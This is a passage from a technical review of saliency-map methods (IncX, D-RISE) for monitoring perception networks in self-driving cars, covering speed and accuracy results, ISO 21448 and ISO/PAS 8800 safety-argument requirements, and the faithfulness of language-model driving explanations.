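|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k | 45–171 | 1.1–2.5 | 37–161 times | 0.93–0.96 | 0.33–0.67 |
| KITTI | 40–129 | 2.2–4.2 | 16–60 times | 0.91–0.93 | 0.43–0.69 |
| nuScenes | 95–226 | 14–39 | 6–9 times | 0.90–0.94 | 0.54–0.71 |
| VIPER | 114–277 | 10–28 | 9–12 times | 0.82–0.91 | 0.42–0.61 |

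The paper describes IncX as two orders of magnitude faster in most cases, but the speed-up is more than 100 times in only one of the 12 comparisons and less than 13 times in half of them.

The paper also doesn't state whether the times are for one frame or a whole video. One frame seems more likely, because D-RISE's 171 seconds would then mean 0.17 seconds per masked copy. For a 100-frame clip, it would mean less than 2 milliseconds per copy, which is implausibly fast for the detector used. If the times are per frame, even the fastest IncX result takes ten times the 100-millisecond budget.

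IncX also does not speed up the first map, which took D-RISE at least 40 seconds in these tests. If a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van, the car would have passed or hit her long before there was a map to carry forward.

IncX's insertion scores, a measure of accuracy, stayed within 5 per cent of D-RISE's. Most deletion scores, where lower is better, were also similar, but one detector's score on nuScenes rose from 0.030 to 0.118. The high correlations between the maps are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because D-RISE used masks of only 4 by 4 cells, and two smooth patches over the same object will tend to correlate. The sufficient pixels overlapped much less, with the lowest IoU, 0.33, in the comparison with the largest speed-up.

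### When the network's reasons change

A map that IncX carries forward contains no new information about why the network made its latest prediction. Suppose a network recognises a cyclist partly by her bicycle, and a parked car then hides the bicycle. The old map would move with her and still highlight the area where the bicycle is now hidden, even if the network now relied on the building behind her.

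IncX is a poor basis for an alarm because its maps change only as the bounding box moves and grows. ThirdEye's most sensitive score measured the change between successive maps. With IncX's maps, that score would stay near zero once software had corrected for these changes, whatever happened inside the network.

The search for sufficient pixels does use the new frame. If the old hot spots no longer trigger the detection, IncX has to include more pixels, and a sudden increase in their number might be a useful warning. Calderón-Peña and colleagues did not test this. The search also assumes that adding pixels to a sufficient set never undoes the detection, but extra context can change a label, as it did for the cow that was labelled a horse when its surroundings were visible.

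Recomputing the saliency map every few frames would limit how outdated it got, but only if the saliency method were fast. With a gradient method that takes 30 milliseconds, there would be little reason to carry a map forward to later frames.

Another shortcut is to train a second network to produce the map in one pass. Calderón-Peña and colleagues object that this network would itself need explaining. It might also be least accurate on rare cases, because it would have seen few of them in training.

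### Why boxes are easier than regions

IncX needs one box per object, which semantic segmentation doesn't provide. Two parked cars that touch in the image form a single car region, which may split in two when a pedestrian walks in front of them. A box around the road isn't useful, and the road's outline changes constantly as the vehicle moves.

Scaling would also distort the map of a cyclist whose legs are moving. Optical flow could move each pixel separately, but it is slow and tends to fail when one object hides another.

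A region can also disappear because its label changes. If a cyclist's label flickers from rider to person, a tracker that follows rider regions loses her just when an engineer would most want an explanation. A separate object tracker could keep following her, but it would need its own detector and would add errors.

### What a safety argument would need

Even if a saliency map could be computed quickly enough, using it to brake or slow a vehicle would require evidence that doing so is safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction. One of its examples is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. A segmentation network that mislabels a cyclist because of the building behind her would have a similar weakness, and the building would be a "triggering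 condition" in the standard's terms.

The safety argument would have to start from a defined hazard, which ISO 21448 ties to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, such as failing to brake for a cyclist in its lane. Labelling a rider as road is not itself a hazard in this sense, so engineers would have to show which labelling errors lead to the failure to brake and that the saliency score responds to those errors. Braking for no reason is also a hazard, so the monitor would need limits on both false alarms and misses.

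The standard uses an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour, and a validation target used to show whether the vehicle meets that criterion. Suppose the criterion allows one needless emergency stop in 10,000 hours. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle meets it, the vehicle would have to drive about 30,000 hours without such a stop. At 10 decisions a second, the criterion allows roughly three false alarms per billion frames.

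Engineers need a separate test to measure how often a monitor misses dangerous errors. If it caught all of 59 independent dangerous errors, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses no more than 5 per cent. These errors would have to come from the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive, which the standard calls its operational design domain, because a test in sunshine does not measure the miss rate in rain at night.

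The vehicle would also need a safe response to an alarm. In ISO 21448, a fallback means that the driver or the system either keeps driving or brings the vehicle to a state of lower risk. An emergency stop could cause a rear-end collision, and a driver needs time to take over.

More false alarms could be acceptable if the car responded to them more gently. The standard suggests judging an unwanted lane-keeping correction by comparing it with a gust of wind. Engineers might similarly let a saliency alarm slow the car only as much as lifting off the accelerator would. That would do little to protect a cyclist 15 metres ahead, but it might help when the network's maps have looked unusual for several seconds.

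It is hard to make a saliency monitor's errors independent of those of the network it checks, because both use the same camera image and weights. Suppose the network misses a cyclist in one of 10,000 encounters and the monitor has a miss rate of one in 100. If their misses are independent, both fail in one encounter in a million. But if the monitor misses half of the network's failures, both fail in one in 20,000. The safety argument therefore has to use the monitor's miss rate on the network's own failures. A radar or lidar check would share fewer weaknesses with the camera network.

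### Monitoring and explanation in the ISO documents

ISO added a clause to the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 on activities after the vehicle is in use, and the introduction mentions field monitoring of incidents. Unlike a runtime monitor, field monitoring collects evidence about vehicles on the road so that engineers can respond to problems later. Saliency maps could help them study the incidents offline and look for triggering conditions.

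ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI. It covers machine learning in general and does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. ISO explains that the uses of AI vary too widely and change too fast for detailed requirements. Manufacturers instead have to build an assurance argument for each project, and they analyse the vehicle's hazards under other standards.

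The guidance applies to AI that performs a driving function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism. A second network that used saliency maps to trigger the brakes would be a safety mechanism. The specification also has sections on choosing metrics and thresholds, technical safety measures during operation, and retraining and reapproving a system after a problem is found in field data.

ISO's August 2024 draft lists "Attention or saliency maps" among training safety measures, in an annex that sets no requirements. Monitoring and architectural redundancy have separate headings. This suggests that the committee saw the maps mainly as a development tool, though it doesn't rule out using them in a monitor.

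Both documents may soon change. ISO lists ISO 21448 as due for revision, and ISO/PAS 8800 reached the same stage in February 2026.

### Explanations from the same pass

A network that produced an explanation along with its action would not need a separate saliency calculation. Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati (2025) argue for this design in *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving*. They point out that a map computed afterwards may highlight things the network never used, or be out of date after the network is updated. They believe that producing the action and a verbal reason in the same forward pass prevents such mismatches.

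XYZ-Drive uses a language model with 11 billion parameters to combine a front-camera image, an overhead map of 25 by 25 metres and the next point on the route. One internal output, the "act" token, determines steering and speed, while another, the "reason" token, starts a short written explanation. On a set of recorded driving scenes, XYZ-Drive succeeded 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for an earlier system.

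That result is evidence about the driving, not the explanations. A network can produce two outputs in the same pass and still base them on different parts of the image. For example, it might slow the vehicle in response to brake lights ahead but write that it is slowing for a pedestrian, because brake lights and pedestrians often appear together in its training data. To check, an engineer could remove the pedestrian from the image and see whether the vehicle still slows down, which is the same kind of test a saliency map needs.

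The training objective that Patapati and colleagues describe penalises steering and speed errors, jerky control and predicted collisions, but not mismatches between the written reason and the action. They did not test whether the explanations were faithful, and they left out the benchmark's clips with human-written explanations because those clips lacked some of the required inputs.

The time saving is also uncertain. Patapati and colleagues say a vehicle must react within roughly 100 milliseconds, but they give no run times. Language models normally write one token (a word or part of a word) per pass, so the steering command could be ready well before the sentence that explains it. At 30 milliseconds per token, a 20-token sentence would take 0.6 seconds.

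For safety, XYZ-Drive relies on a separate collision predictor that can override the language model when contact is likely. The predictor doesn't need the written explanation to do this.

A segmentation network could offer a stronger guarantee if it computed each label only from the evidence it displayed. Hiding the rest of the image then could not change the label. The evidence would have to be pixels, because internal features can carry information from elsewhere in the frame.
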